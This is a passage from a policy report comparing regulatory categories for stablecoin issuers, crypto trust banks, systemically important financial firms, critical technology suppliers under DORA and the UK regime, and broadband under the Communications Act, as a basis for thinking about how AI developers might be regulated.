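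The ICBA has also tried to avoid the problem that ended *Lacewell*, in which New York could point to no applicant. It cites actual approvals and says that two of its members, each with less than $2.5 billion in assets, spend more than $1.5 million a year on regulatory requirements that crypto trust banks largely escape, and have already lost hundreds of thousands of dollars of business to such companies. The court must still decide whether this is enough, since several of the approvals are conditional and Protego's bank might again fail to open.

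The case was still pending in late November 2026, when Hare and colleagues noted that the rule, the letter and the existing charters remained valid. The ICBA has not asked the court to cancel every crypto company's charter, but a ruling against Protego on the meaning of the statute would leave similar banks' charters open to challenge.

### The GENIUS Act's licence for stablecoin issuers

Congress created a new category for stablecoins in the *GENIUS Act*, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025. To qualify as a "payment stablecoin", a token must be used, or designed to be used, for payment or settlement. Its issuer must be obliged to redeem it for a fixed amount of money and must lead holders to expect a stable value. Bitcoin falls outside the definition because nobody has promised to redeem it. The Act also excludes bank deposits, national currencies and securities, but a licensed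 issuer's token does not become a security merely because it meets the definition of a payment stablecoin.

The Act creates a licence in the strict sense, because only a "permitted payment stablecoin issuer" may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in a violation faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to five years in prison, or both. The Act also works through other businesses. From July 2028, crypto exchanges and similar firms generally may not sell Americans a stablecoin from an issuer that lacks permission. Hadfield's registration proposal for AI models would work through commercial buyers in a similar way.

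A company can become a permitted issuer in several ways:

- An insured bank or credit union can issue through a subsidiary, with approval from its federal regulator.
- A company that is not a bank, an uninsured national bank or the federally licensed branch of a foreign bank can seek approval from the OCC.
- A company established under state law can seek approval from a state regulator, within a size limit.

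Foreign issuers have a separate registration route. Public companies outside finance, such as large retailers or technology companies, face a higher barrier. Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* explains that they generally need unanimous approval to issue a stablecoin from a committee made up of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

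The uninsured national banks in the second route include trust banks, so the new licence made the disputed charter more valuable. A trust bank that wants to issue a stablecoin needs both its charter and a separate approval under the Act. The ICBA argues that the Act's reference to uninsured national banks cannot validate charters that were unlawful when the OCC granted them. The Act allows such a bank to issue stablecoins if the OCC has chartered it, but doesn't specify which companies the OCC may charter. It also doesn't regulate crypto in general. Gibson Dunn lists the permitted activities as issuing and redeeming stablecoins, managing the reserves, providing related custody and directly supporting that work. Running a general crypto exchange is not on the list, so a firm that does this needs other legal authority.

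### Duties for a business that can suffer a run

The main danger in a stablecoin is a run. If holders suspect that the issuer cannot pay everyone, each has a reason to redeem before the others, and the issuer may have to sell assets at a loss to pay them. To address this, the Act requires an issuer to hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins, in assets such as cash, bank deposits it can withdraw on demand and Treasury securities that mature within 93 days.

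The OCC set detailed requirements for the issuers it supervises in a rule of October 21, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) describes the main limits. At least 5% of reserves must be in accounts that the issuer can draw on at once, and no more than 40% may be exposed to any one counterparty, with some exceptions. The issuer must normally redeem within two business days. A company with $8 billion of a single stablecoin and equal reserves would need at least $400 million in immediately available money and could have no more than $3.2 billion exposed to one counterparty. If customers ask to redeem more than $800 million, or 10% of the coins, in 24 hours, the company must notify the OCC within a day.

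The OCC first proposed extending the redemption deadline automatically to seven days once requests passed 10%. Commenters warned that this could make a run worse, since holders who saw requests approaching the limit would rush to redeem before then. The final rule leaves any extension to the OCC, which expects to grant few.

These duties fit the business better than deposit insurance or community lending obligations would, because Congress wrote them for companies that take in money and promise to return it but do not lend it out as banks do. The ban on interest, which stops issuers from paying holders merely for keeping a stablecoin, has been harder to design. Ludwig thinks the ban suggests that Congress did not want stablecoins to resemble deposits. But other companies, such as exchanges, have offered "rewards" to people who hold stablecoins, with much the same effect for the customer.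 The OCC proposed to presume that certain payments through affiliates and partners broke the ban, then dropped the presumption because it might catch lawful arrangements and miss unlawful ones. It will instead judge each arrangement on its facts.

### The $10 billion limit on state supervision

An issuer with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding may choose state supervision if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. The same three-member committee decides whether to certify a state's regime. According to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*, an issuer that passes the limit must move to the federal regime within 360 days or obtain a waiver to stay with the state. In deciding on a waiver, federal regulators may consider the issuer's capital, its regulatory record and the strength of the state's framework. The Lobby News' bill summary, *S. 1582*, lists a third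 option, which is to stop issuing.

Suppose a state-supervised company has $9.6 billion of stablecoins outstanding and sells another $500 million. Its business has not changed, but at $10.1 billion it exceeds the GENIUS Act's $10 billion limit for state supervision. The Act gives the company nearly a year to adjust after it passes the limit, whereas the EU's test for securities dealers relies on averaging. Congress also included a waiver from the beginning, which the EU did not.

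The trigger also measures the relevant risk more directly than the EU's total-assets test. Every outstanding stablecoin is a claim its holder can redeem, so the total indicates how large a run could become, though not how likely one is. That limitation is a reason to require similar rules for issuers above and below the trigger and to allow waivers.

The arrangement has no track record yet, because the Act takes effect on January 18, 2027. When the OCC published its final rule, it had not begun to accept applications from issuers, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reported in early November that the rules of the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the credit union regulator were still proposals, as were the Treasury's principles for judging state regimes. More than a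 year after the Act settled who needed a licence, many prospective applicants still lacked final rules.

### Two EU authorisations for one transfer

The EU created a separate category for crypto firms in the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). A company that exchanges, stores or transfers crypto-assets for customers needs MiCA authorisation as a crypto-asset service provider. E-money tokens are a class of crypto-asset that holds its value by reference to a single official currency, such as the euro. Savoie notes in *When do crypto firms need additional EU licences for stablecoin transfers* that this class includes most stablecoins.

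The overlap with payments law comes from two definitions. MiCA deems e-money tokens to be electronic money, as Mondaq's *Interplay Between PSD2 And MiCA* (2025) points out. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) regulates payments made with "funds", which include electronic money. A crypto firm that sends €500 in e-money tokens from a customer in Lyon to a supplier in Milan is therefore transferring a crypto-asset under MiCA, which requires one authorisation, and making a payment under PSD2, which can require another. If the customer had sent bitcoin, only MiCA would apply, because bitcoin is not electronic money. Chambers' *EBA’s Opinion on PSD2 and MiCA* describes the result as two separate authorisations for what is essentially one activity.

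One reasonable argument for applying payments law is that a customer who pays with a token can lose money to fraud or a mistaken transfer just as easily as one who pays from a bank account. But the EU could have written payments law's protections into the crypto authorisation instead of making firms apply twice. The GENIUS Act avoided one comparable problem by stating what a payment stablecoin is not, whereas MiCA created a new category for e-money tokens and also declared that they belonged to an existing one.

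In December 2024 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to clarify the position. The EBA answered with a no-action letter, a formal statement advising authorities temporarily not to enforce a rule. It had taken a similar approach to securities dealers. The EBA's *EBA publishes No Action letter on the interplay between Payment Services Directive* (2025), dated 10 June, urged the EU institutions to ensure that future law does not require two authorisations for the same activity. It advised national authorities, in the meantime, to require authorisation under PSD2 from only a specified subset of crypto firms that deal in e-money tokens, and to enforce this only after 2 March 2026.

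In its no-action letter, the EBA told authorities to treat the transfer of e-money tokens as a payment service, which confirmed that some firms needed the second authorisation. The EBA had little choice, because the legislature had expressly classed the tokens as electronic money. The EBA could postpone the consequences of that provision, but only the legislature could repeal it.

The relief ended on 2 March 2026. From then on, under the EBA's advice, a crypto firm in the specified subset needed authorisation under PSD2 as well as MiCA. A lasting solution depends on the EU's next payments laws, the Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA No Action letter on the interplay between PSD2/3 and MiCA* (2025) estimated the wait for them at two to three years from the letter, or until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The firms may therefore have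 to obtain a second authorisation that the EBA wants future legislation to make unnecessary.

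## Insurers and cloud providers designated as critical to finance

Some European crypto firms need a second authorisation only because two definitions overlap, but lawmakers have also added second regimes on purpose. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed a council of regulators to put large insurers and other non-banks under Federal Reserve supervision while they kept their existing licences. The EU and the United Kingdom later gave financial regulators powers over technology suppliers that need no financial licence, such as Amazon's cloud business. Under all three regimes, an authority has to designate each firm individually. European supervisors expect to designate an AI developer before long.

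### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

In September 2008 the insurance group AIG nearly collapsed. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, but another part of the group had sold banks guarantees on mortgage securities. When those securities lost value, AIG could not supply the collateral it owed, and the US government rescued it. The federal agency responsible for the whole group specialised in savings institutions and had not stopped the guarantees from accumulating.

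The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. Section 113 of the Act lets FSOC designate a non-bank financial company on either of two grounds:

- "Material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States.
- The nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could do so, even if the company itself is sound.

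Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree. Only a company "predominantly engaged" in financial activities is eligible, meaning finance accounts for at least 85% of its revenue or assets.

Under guidance adopted in 2012, FSOC reviewed companies in three stages. It first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied those companies using public information and information their existing regulators held. In the last stage it asked the company for data, voted on a proposed designation, offered a hearing and voted again. Meeting FSOC's thresholds only put a company under study, whereas the EU's €30 billion test for securities dealers obliges a firm to apply for a new licence.

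FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013, followed by the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. It relied on the distress ground each time. The companies kept their existing licences, and state regulators continued to supervise the insurance subsidiaries. According to National Law Review's *MetLife Wins Round Government's Dodd-Frank Act SIFI Designation*, designation added supervision by the Federal Reserve and stricter prudential rules, which are meant to keep a firm solvent. Each company also had to write a "living will", a plan for winding itself up without a rescue.

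The new duties suited GE Capital better than the insurers. GE Capital lent money and borrowed heavily in short-term markets, much as a large bank does, and in 2015 the Federal Reserve applied many of its large-bank rules to it. Most of what a life insurer owes is not due for decades, so capital rules written for banks are a poor measure of its risks. Congress had to amend Dodd-Frank in 2014 to let the Federal Reserve write separate capital rules for insurers. The Federal Reserve sought comment on such rules in 2016 but had not finished them when the last designated insurer left its supervision in 2018.

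### Why a court set aside MetLife's designation

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) voted nine to one to designate MetLife, the largest life insurer in the United States. The dissenter held the seat that the law reserves for an insurance expert. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, FSOC reasoned that a failing MetLife could damage the financial system by causing losses for companies that had lent to it or traded with it, or by having to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone.

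MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set the designation aside. She rejected MetLife's claim that it was ineligible, accepting that it could count as predominantly engaged in finance, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016). But she found the process "fatally flawed" for three reasons.

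One was that FSOC had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress. The 2012 guidance had separated factors that measure the damage a company's failure would do from those that measure how vulnerable the company is to failing. With MetLife, FSOC assumed the distress and examined only the consequences. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, wrote that FSOC had ignored, or at least abandoned, two of its own definitions. An agency may change its interpretation of a statute if it explains why, but FSOC could not explain a change that it insisted it had not made.

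The other definition FSOC abandoned was that of a threat to financial stability, which the guidance described as one severe enough to do significant harm to the wider economy. FSOC had added up other firms' exposures without estimating their actual losses. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $1 billion against $900 million of collateral. The bank's gross exposure is $1 billion, but if the insurer fails and the collateral keeps its value, the bank loses $100 million. Midpage's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a digest of the case, records FSOC's reply that collateral can shift the danger without removing it. That is a fair point, since a bank that sells collateral into a falling market passes part of the loss to others, but FSOC had made no reasoned estimate of that effect either.

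Collyer's remaining reason was that FSOC had ignored costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had struck down a power plant rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had refused to consider costs when deciding whether to regulate. FSOC argued that the cost to MetLife was irrelevant to whether MetLife's distress could threaten the economy. According to Dechert's *MetLife opinion turns the tables on FSOC*, Collyer answered that a regulator who ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does significantly more harm than good. MetLife had also argued that billions of dollars in compliance costs could make it more likely to fail.

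Cost and likelihood are connected. If designation only makes failure less likely, its expected benefit each year is

benefit = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *p*₀ is the chance that the company fails in a given year without designation, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *L* is the damage a failure would do to the economy. Take a failure that would cost $200 billion. If designation cuts the yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.3%, the benefit is $400 million a year, which would justify compliance costs of $300 million. If it cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, the benefit is $200 million and the same costs are too high. A regulator who won't estimate the likelihood of failure cannot do this calculation at all.

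The result in this example depends on fractions of a percentage point that nobody can measure with confidence, which shows why Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected so strongly to the ruling. In American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*, Lew says FSOC exists to deal with very low probability events, and that the failures of AIG and Lehman Brothers would have looked highly unlikely before the crisis. This is a serious argument against requiring precise forecasts, but a weaker defence of what FSOC did, because FSOC could have openly changed its guidance before designating MetLife.

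A regulator that wants to single out a firm under a similar statute should therefore follow its published criteria or explain why it is changing them, estimate the losses the firm's failure would cause, and weigh the burden on the firm. Cornelius Hurley, a law professor at Boston University, told American Banker that FSOC could simply designate MetLife again with a fuller explanation, but thought the requirement to weigh costs would have much broader effects. The decision has limited authority because no higher court has ruled on whether Collyer was right. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration.

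### How the other designations ended

FSOC must review every designation at least once a year, and GE Capital used this process to have its designation removed. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of its finance business, saying that one aim was to end the designation. It also had a commercial reason, since investors valued its industrial businesses more highly. By 2016 GE Capital had cut its assets, previously over $500 billion, by more than half, reduced its short-term borrowing and disposed of its US banks. FSOC removed the designation that June.

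GE Capital removed the features that had made it dangerous, and the regulator lifted its designation, which is how a designation based on size and connections is supposed to end. Whether the economy became safer depends on who bought the loans. Spreading them among a hundred small lenders may be less dangerous than leaving them with GE Capital, but some of the buyers were large banks.

In September 2017 FSOC ended its designation of AIG, which had also shrunk a great deal since the crisis. It ended Prudential's designation in October 2018, although Prudential had more assets than when FSOC designated it. By then FSOC had new members, who judged the risk of forced asset sales lower than their predecessors had. That decision shows how much the category depended on the judgement of the council's members.

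### The changes in FSOC's guidance since 2019

In 2019, during the first Trump administration, FSOC rewrote its guidance to favour an activities-based approach. If several insurers were lending securities in a risky way, FSOC would first ask their regulators to limit the practice across the market, and would designate a single insurer only if this failed. It also committed to weighing the costs and benefits of designation and assessing how likely a company was to fall into financial distress, as Collyer had required. Under President Biden, FSOC dropped these commitments in 2023, which made it easier to designate a company.

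On March 25, 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose returning to its earlier policy of considering individual companies only after an activities-based approach had proved inadequate. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) point out that the tests of cost and likelihood follow the *MetLife* decision. The proposal also includes an "off-ramp". According to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), FSOC would tell a company or its regulators how a risk could be addressed, and allow time to address it, before designating the company. GE Capital had to work out its own exit after it was designated, but the off-ramp would let a company make similar changes beforehand and avoid designation.

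FSOC would also have to consider obstacles to economic growth when it identifies risks to stability. A company could then also argue against designation on the grounds that the cost of supervision would slow growth.

The proposal was not yet final in the autumn. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July 15 meeting records that FSOC was still working on the text. On September 29, FSOC discussed household finances and bank supervision and approved its budget, but reported no decision on the guidance. The dispute has had little practical effect so far. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has designated no company in more than a decade, under either version of the guidance.

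### The EU's critical technology providers

A bank can also stop working because a supplier fails. If several banks run their payments on one company's cloud servers, an outage there stops payments at all of them at once, however much capital they hold. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage this risk in their contracts. It also lets the three European financial authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) designate the most important suppliers for direct oversight.

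Under DORA's four criteria, the authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began by collecting these registers. The authorities therefore have a list of who depends on whom, which FSOC lacked with MetLife, but the registers still do not show how much each customer would lose if a supplier failed.

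On November 18, 2025, they published the first list, which names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Each company has one of the authorities as its "lead overseer", which can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

A company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. That is up to €1 million a day for a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover. There is no such fine for rejecting a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks and insurers to suspend or end their use of the service. This is the strongest sanction, and like the GENIUS Act's limits on crypto exchanges, it works through other businesses.

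Most of the largest suppliers are American, which limits European control. DORA bars financial firms from using a designated supplier from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. The list of designated suppliers names some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would gain over cloud providers.

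A list can also miss important firms. On the day the authorities published theirs, a faulty configuration change at the internet services company Cloudflare caused hours of disruption worldwide, including at online brokers and trading platforms. A-Team Insight noted that Cloudflare was not on the list. Designation also does not prevent outages. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* describes a Google Cloud failure in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November.

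### Critical third parties in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes the usual steps. A financial regulator recommends a company, the Treasury writes to the company if it sees merit in the recommendation, and a three-month period follows before the decision. The Treasury then designates the company by making regulations.

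The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026 and covered the British or European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock, best known as a fund manager, also sells investment management software to other institutions.

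Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly and can make and enforce rules for them. These powers cover only the systemic services that a supplier sells to the financial sector. The FCA stresses in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that designation "is not the same as authorisation". Microsoft can still sell cloud services to British banks without permission, as it could before July.

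### AI developers and the two lists

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or publicly announced a formal proposal to do so. In the UK, a regulator makes a recommendation and the Treasury writes to the company before any designation, so a proposal could exist before the public hears of it. Google is a partial exception, since it develops frontier models and its cloud business is on both lists. But the cloud business was listed because the financial sector relies on its services, and the UK designation covers only Google Cloud's European subsidiary.

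European supervisors expect this to change. On December 2, Marc Andries, joint oversight director for DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining. DORA lets a supplier ask for designation, and AI companies may want it because a bank may prefer a supplier that its own regulators already inspect. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that the officials gave no timetable.

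DORA already affects AI developers through their customers. In July 2026 the three European authorities published a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement imposes no legal duties on developers. But banks must include certain terms in their technology contracts, including rights to audit the supplier and to leave the contract, and a developer that wants banks as customers has to accept them.

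The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, concluded that regulators were doing too little about the risks of AI, which more than 75% of UK financial firms were using. The Committee was worried that these firms relied on a small number of American technology companies, and it told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical to finance by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence on possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

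With a few weeks of 2026 left, the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no specialist AI developers. The Committee welcomed the July designations. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, it also said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as financial companies use AI more widely.

FSOC cannot designate an AI developer, because such a company earns far less than 85% of its revenue from finance. FSOC has an AI Working Group and has joined the Treasury in holding four AI roundtables with industry, but it would need a new statute to go further.

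### Systemic financial firms and frontier AI developers

The case for treating a frontier developer like a systemic financial firm is that many financial firms may depend on the same model. Suppose 40 banks use one model to screen payments for fraud. If the service goes down, all 40 lose their screening. If the model misses a certain kind of fraud, all 40 miss it, and a criminal who discovers the flaw at one bank can exploit it at the others. No bank can see this shared risk from its own contract, which is a good reason for an authority to collect all the contracts centrally. The dependence may also be hidden, because a bank can buy software from one company without thinking much about whose model it uses.

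DORA's criterion of how easily a supplier can be replaced also works well for AI. A bank that can switch to another developer's model in an afternoon is less exposed than one that has spent two years adapting its systems to a single model. The duties to test, report incidents and plan for outages fit a developer about as well as they fit a cloud company.

The analogy fails because DORA designates providers for their importance to finance, regardless of what their models can do. A developer whose modest model answers customer questions for half the banks in Europe could meet all of DORA's criteria, while a developer with no bank customers would meet none, even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Financial authorities have no reason to test for weapons knowledge, and designation gives no assurance that a model lacks it.

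Timing is another difference. Authorities designate a supplier after banks have come to rely on it, which is early enough to prepare for an outage. But some of the most serious risks from AI arise earlier, during training or when a developer uses a model internally before selling it.

An AI developer could also leave the category without becoming less dangerous. GE Capital became less dangerous as it sold its loans, but an AI developer that lost most of its financial customers could drop off the EU's list with its most capable model unchanged. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies.

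The *MetLife* decision suggests that extending designation to these dangers would be hard. A US agency that had to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, with and without supervision, would have far less evidence than FSOC had for insurers, which have failed often enough to leave a record. Congress could avoid part of that problem by setting an automatic trigger, as the EU did for securities dealers, or by telling the agency expressly how to weigh uncertain risks.

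British MPs have already treated the two problems separately. In November 2026, four months after the first critical third party designations, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards. The gaps, which Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists, include the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt unsafe development. Designating OpenAI as a critical third party would help with incident reports, but only for services it sells to the financial sector, and it would not let a financial regulator stop a training run.

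## Broadband as a utility service and as an information service

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved internet providers as a group, rather than one by one, back and forth between two categories that Congress defined in 1996, one with duties derived from utility regulation and one with very few duties. A federal appeals court ended the switching in January 2025. Some scholars and politicians now want to regulate AI developers as utilities, and one of their proposals takes its central rule from the same communications law.

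### The two categories in the Communications Act

Congress borrowed from railroad and public utility law when it passed the Communications Act in 1934. A farm town with one railroad had no other good way to ship its grain, so the law made railroads serve the public on fair terms. Title II of the Act imposes similar duties on "common carriers" such as telephone companies, which must charge reasonable prices, not discriminate among customers, let other carriers connect to their networks and pay into a fund for universal service.

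In 1996 Congress amended the Communications Act and defined two kinds of service. A company that sells the public transmission between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received", offers a "telecommunications service" and is a common carrier. An "information service" offers the capability to generate, store, process or retrieve information, among other things, by means of telecommunications. A company that offers only this is not a common carrier, and the FCC has much less power over it. The Sixth Circuit, in the decision that ended the dispute, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), traces the distinction to a 1980 FCC ruling that separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services, in which a computer processes data or lets customers interact with stored data.

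Internet access was once easy to divide between these two categories. In the late 1990s most households dialled their internet provider over an ordinary telephone line. The telephone company carried the call, and a different company connected the caller to the web. In 1998 the FCC therefore treated internet access as an information service and the first broadband telephone lines, sold as transmission alone, as a telecommunications service.

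Then cable and telephone companies began to sell the line and internet access as one product. When a customer watches a film on Netflix, the provider delivers the data unchanged, which looks like telecommunications. But the customer is also using the connection to retrieve a file from a distant computer, which looks like an information service. Congress had no category for a product that is both. Tom Wheeler, who later chaired the FCC, describes an earlier failure of the same kind in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*. Before 1996, telephone, broadcasting and cable each had their own rules, and those divisions stopped working once all three could send content digitally.

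### The cable ruling, *Brand X* and *Verizon*

In 2002 the FCC ruled that internet access over cable was only an information service. It reasoned that customers bought internet access as a single product and did not buy transmission separately, even though the cable company owned the wire into their homes.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this ruling in June 2005 in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services*. The dispute was about whether a cable company that uses transmission to provide internet access is also "offering" transmission to the customer. The Court found the word "offering" ambiguous and, under the Chevron rule then in force, accepted the FCC's reading as permissible. The FCC soon gave the same status to internet access over telephone lines, power lines and mobile networks.

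The FCC then wanted to add one utility-style duty to the light category. "Net neutrality" rules stop an internet provider from blocking, slowing or favouring particular websites and applications. In 2008 the FCC ruled against Comcast for secretly slowing file-sharing traffic, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order. In 2010 the FCC adopted general neutrality rules without changing broadband's category. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach in *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), holding that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers under Title II. The FCC could therefore no longer add the duty while leaving providers in their existing category, and had to either reclassify them or give up neutrality.

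### Three reclassifications between 2015 and 2024

In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It argued then, and again in 2024, that people mainly use their internet provider to reach other companies' services. Netflix and Google provide the information, and the internet provider only carries it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016 as a permissible reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

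In December 2017, under President Trump, the FCC voted to return broadband to the lightly regulated category. It relied on a broad reading of "capability" in the definition of an information service, which included the potential to use information held elsewhere. The neutrality rules lapsed with the change. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld this order too, again under Chevron. The court had now approved opposite classifications within about three years, although Congress had not changed the definitions.

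The FCC returned to the 2015 position in 2024, under President Biden. It needed a second argument for mobile broadband, because mobile services are common carriers only if they connect with "the public switched network". Congress wrote that phrase in 1993, when it commonly meant the telephone network. The FCC read it to include networks that use internet addresses as well as telephone numbers.

### The Sixth Circuit's decision

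Industry associations challenged the 2024 order in several courts, and a judicial panel assigned the cases to the Sixth Circuit. Before oral argument, the Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference in *Loper Bright*. On January 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit held that internet providers offer only an information service and set the order aside.

The judges based their reading on the phrase "offering of a capability". Under their reading, a company provides an information service if it lets customers retrieve information that others have stored, even if it stores and processes none itself. An internet provider does at least that. The judges also cited a provision of the 1996 law that describes some information services as providing access to the internet, and the FCC's own view for most of the time since. On mobile broadband, they held that "the" public switched network meant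 one particular network, the telephone system.

The FCC made the good counterargument that, on the court's reading, even a telephone company, the standard example of a common carrier, might offer an information service, because a person who calls a help line also retrieves information from someone else. The judges replied that "information" here means stored knowledge, such as computer data, whereas a telephone company transmits words that the caller creates during the call. This keeps telephones in the utility category, but it oddly means that two people who talk by telephone are using a telecommunications service, while if they hold the same conversation by video over broadband, the company that carries it is offering an information service.

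In 2016 and 2019, when courts still deferred to agencies, the FCC needed only a permissible reading of the statute, and courts upheld both classifications. In 2025 the judges no longer deferred and had to find the best reading, so they could accept at most one of the two. The end of deference also made the agency's history more important, because *Loper Bright* lets judges give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the statute was enacted and held consistently. The judges acknowledged the FCC's technical expertise but said it could not override the text. They decided the case without the major questions doctrine, which an earlier panel had relied on when it suspended the order in August 2024. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* observes that courts may need that doctrine less often now that they no longer defer.

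The Sixth Circuit held that it was not bound by *Brand X*, even though older rulings based on Chevron remain valid. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had approved one action, the 2002 cable ruling, and had not fixed the meaning of the statute for every later order. Another appeals court could therefore interpret the statute for itself, and Davis Polk expects more disagreements of this kind between courts.

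Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*, state neutrality laws remain in effect, so a provider's duties can differ by state. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the FCC, argues in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that the 2024 order would probably also have ended the sale of customers' location data without their consent.

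### Forbearance

Some Title II duties suited a telephone monopoly better than an internet provider. The Communications Act gives the FCC an unusual power to deal with such misfits, called forbearance, which works in three steps:

1. The FCC classifies a service as telecommunications, and all the duties of a common carrier apply.
2. It examines the duties individually. To suspend one, it must find that the rule is not needed to keep prices and practices fair or to protect consumers, and that suspending it is in the public interest.
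3. It suspends the rules that meet this test and enforces the rest.

In a 2024 order, the FCC suspended price regulation of broadband, the duty to file price lists, and some reporting and enforcement provisions. Government lawyers told the Sixth Circuit that the order removed "the bulk" of Title II's requirements. Suppose a provider sells home internet for $60 a month. Under the full rules, it would have to file that price, and the FCC could order a lower one. With those rules suspended, it could raise the price to $80 without asking the FCC, but it still could not slow Netflix down to favour its own video service.

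Forbearance lets a regulator keep a useful duty and drop unsuitable ones. This makes it more flexible than the EU's waiver for large securities dealers, which covers only whether a firm must become a bank. Forbearance also has a firmer legal basis than the European Banking Authority's advice not to enforce payments law against some crypto firms, because Congress gave the FCC the power to suspend rules.

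Forbearance is still a poor substitute for a new category. The reduced set of duties depends on the heavier classification, so it disappeared when the Sixth Circuit rejected that classification for broadband. Forbearance can also only remove duties, so if a service creates a risk that the old category never covered, the regulator must find authority for a new rule elsewhere. And providers cannot fully rely on it, because a later FCC could decide that price regulation is necessary. Forbearance works best where a firm clearly belongs in the heavier category and only some of the duties are out of date. Some duties were outdated for broadband, but it did not clearly belong in that category.

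### The case for treating AI developers as utilities

The FCC could not make an AI developer a common carrier under the 1996 definitions, because a chatbot processes a user's words and generates something new instead of carrying them unchanged to another person. In its 2024 order, the FCC read the utility category broadly but still listed machine learning among the information services that companies provide over the internet. Regulating AI developers as utilities would therefore require a new statute.

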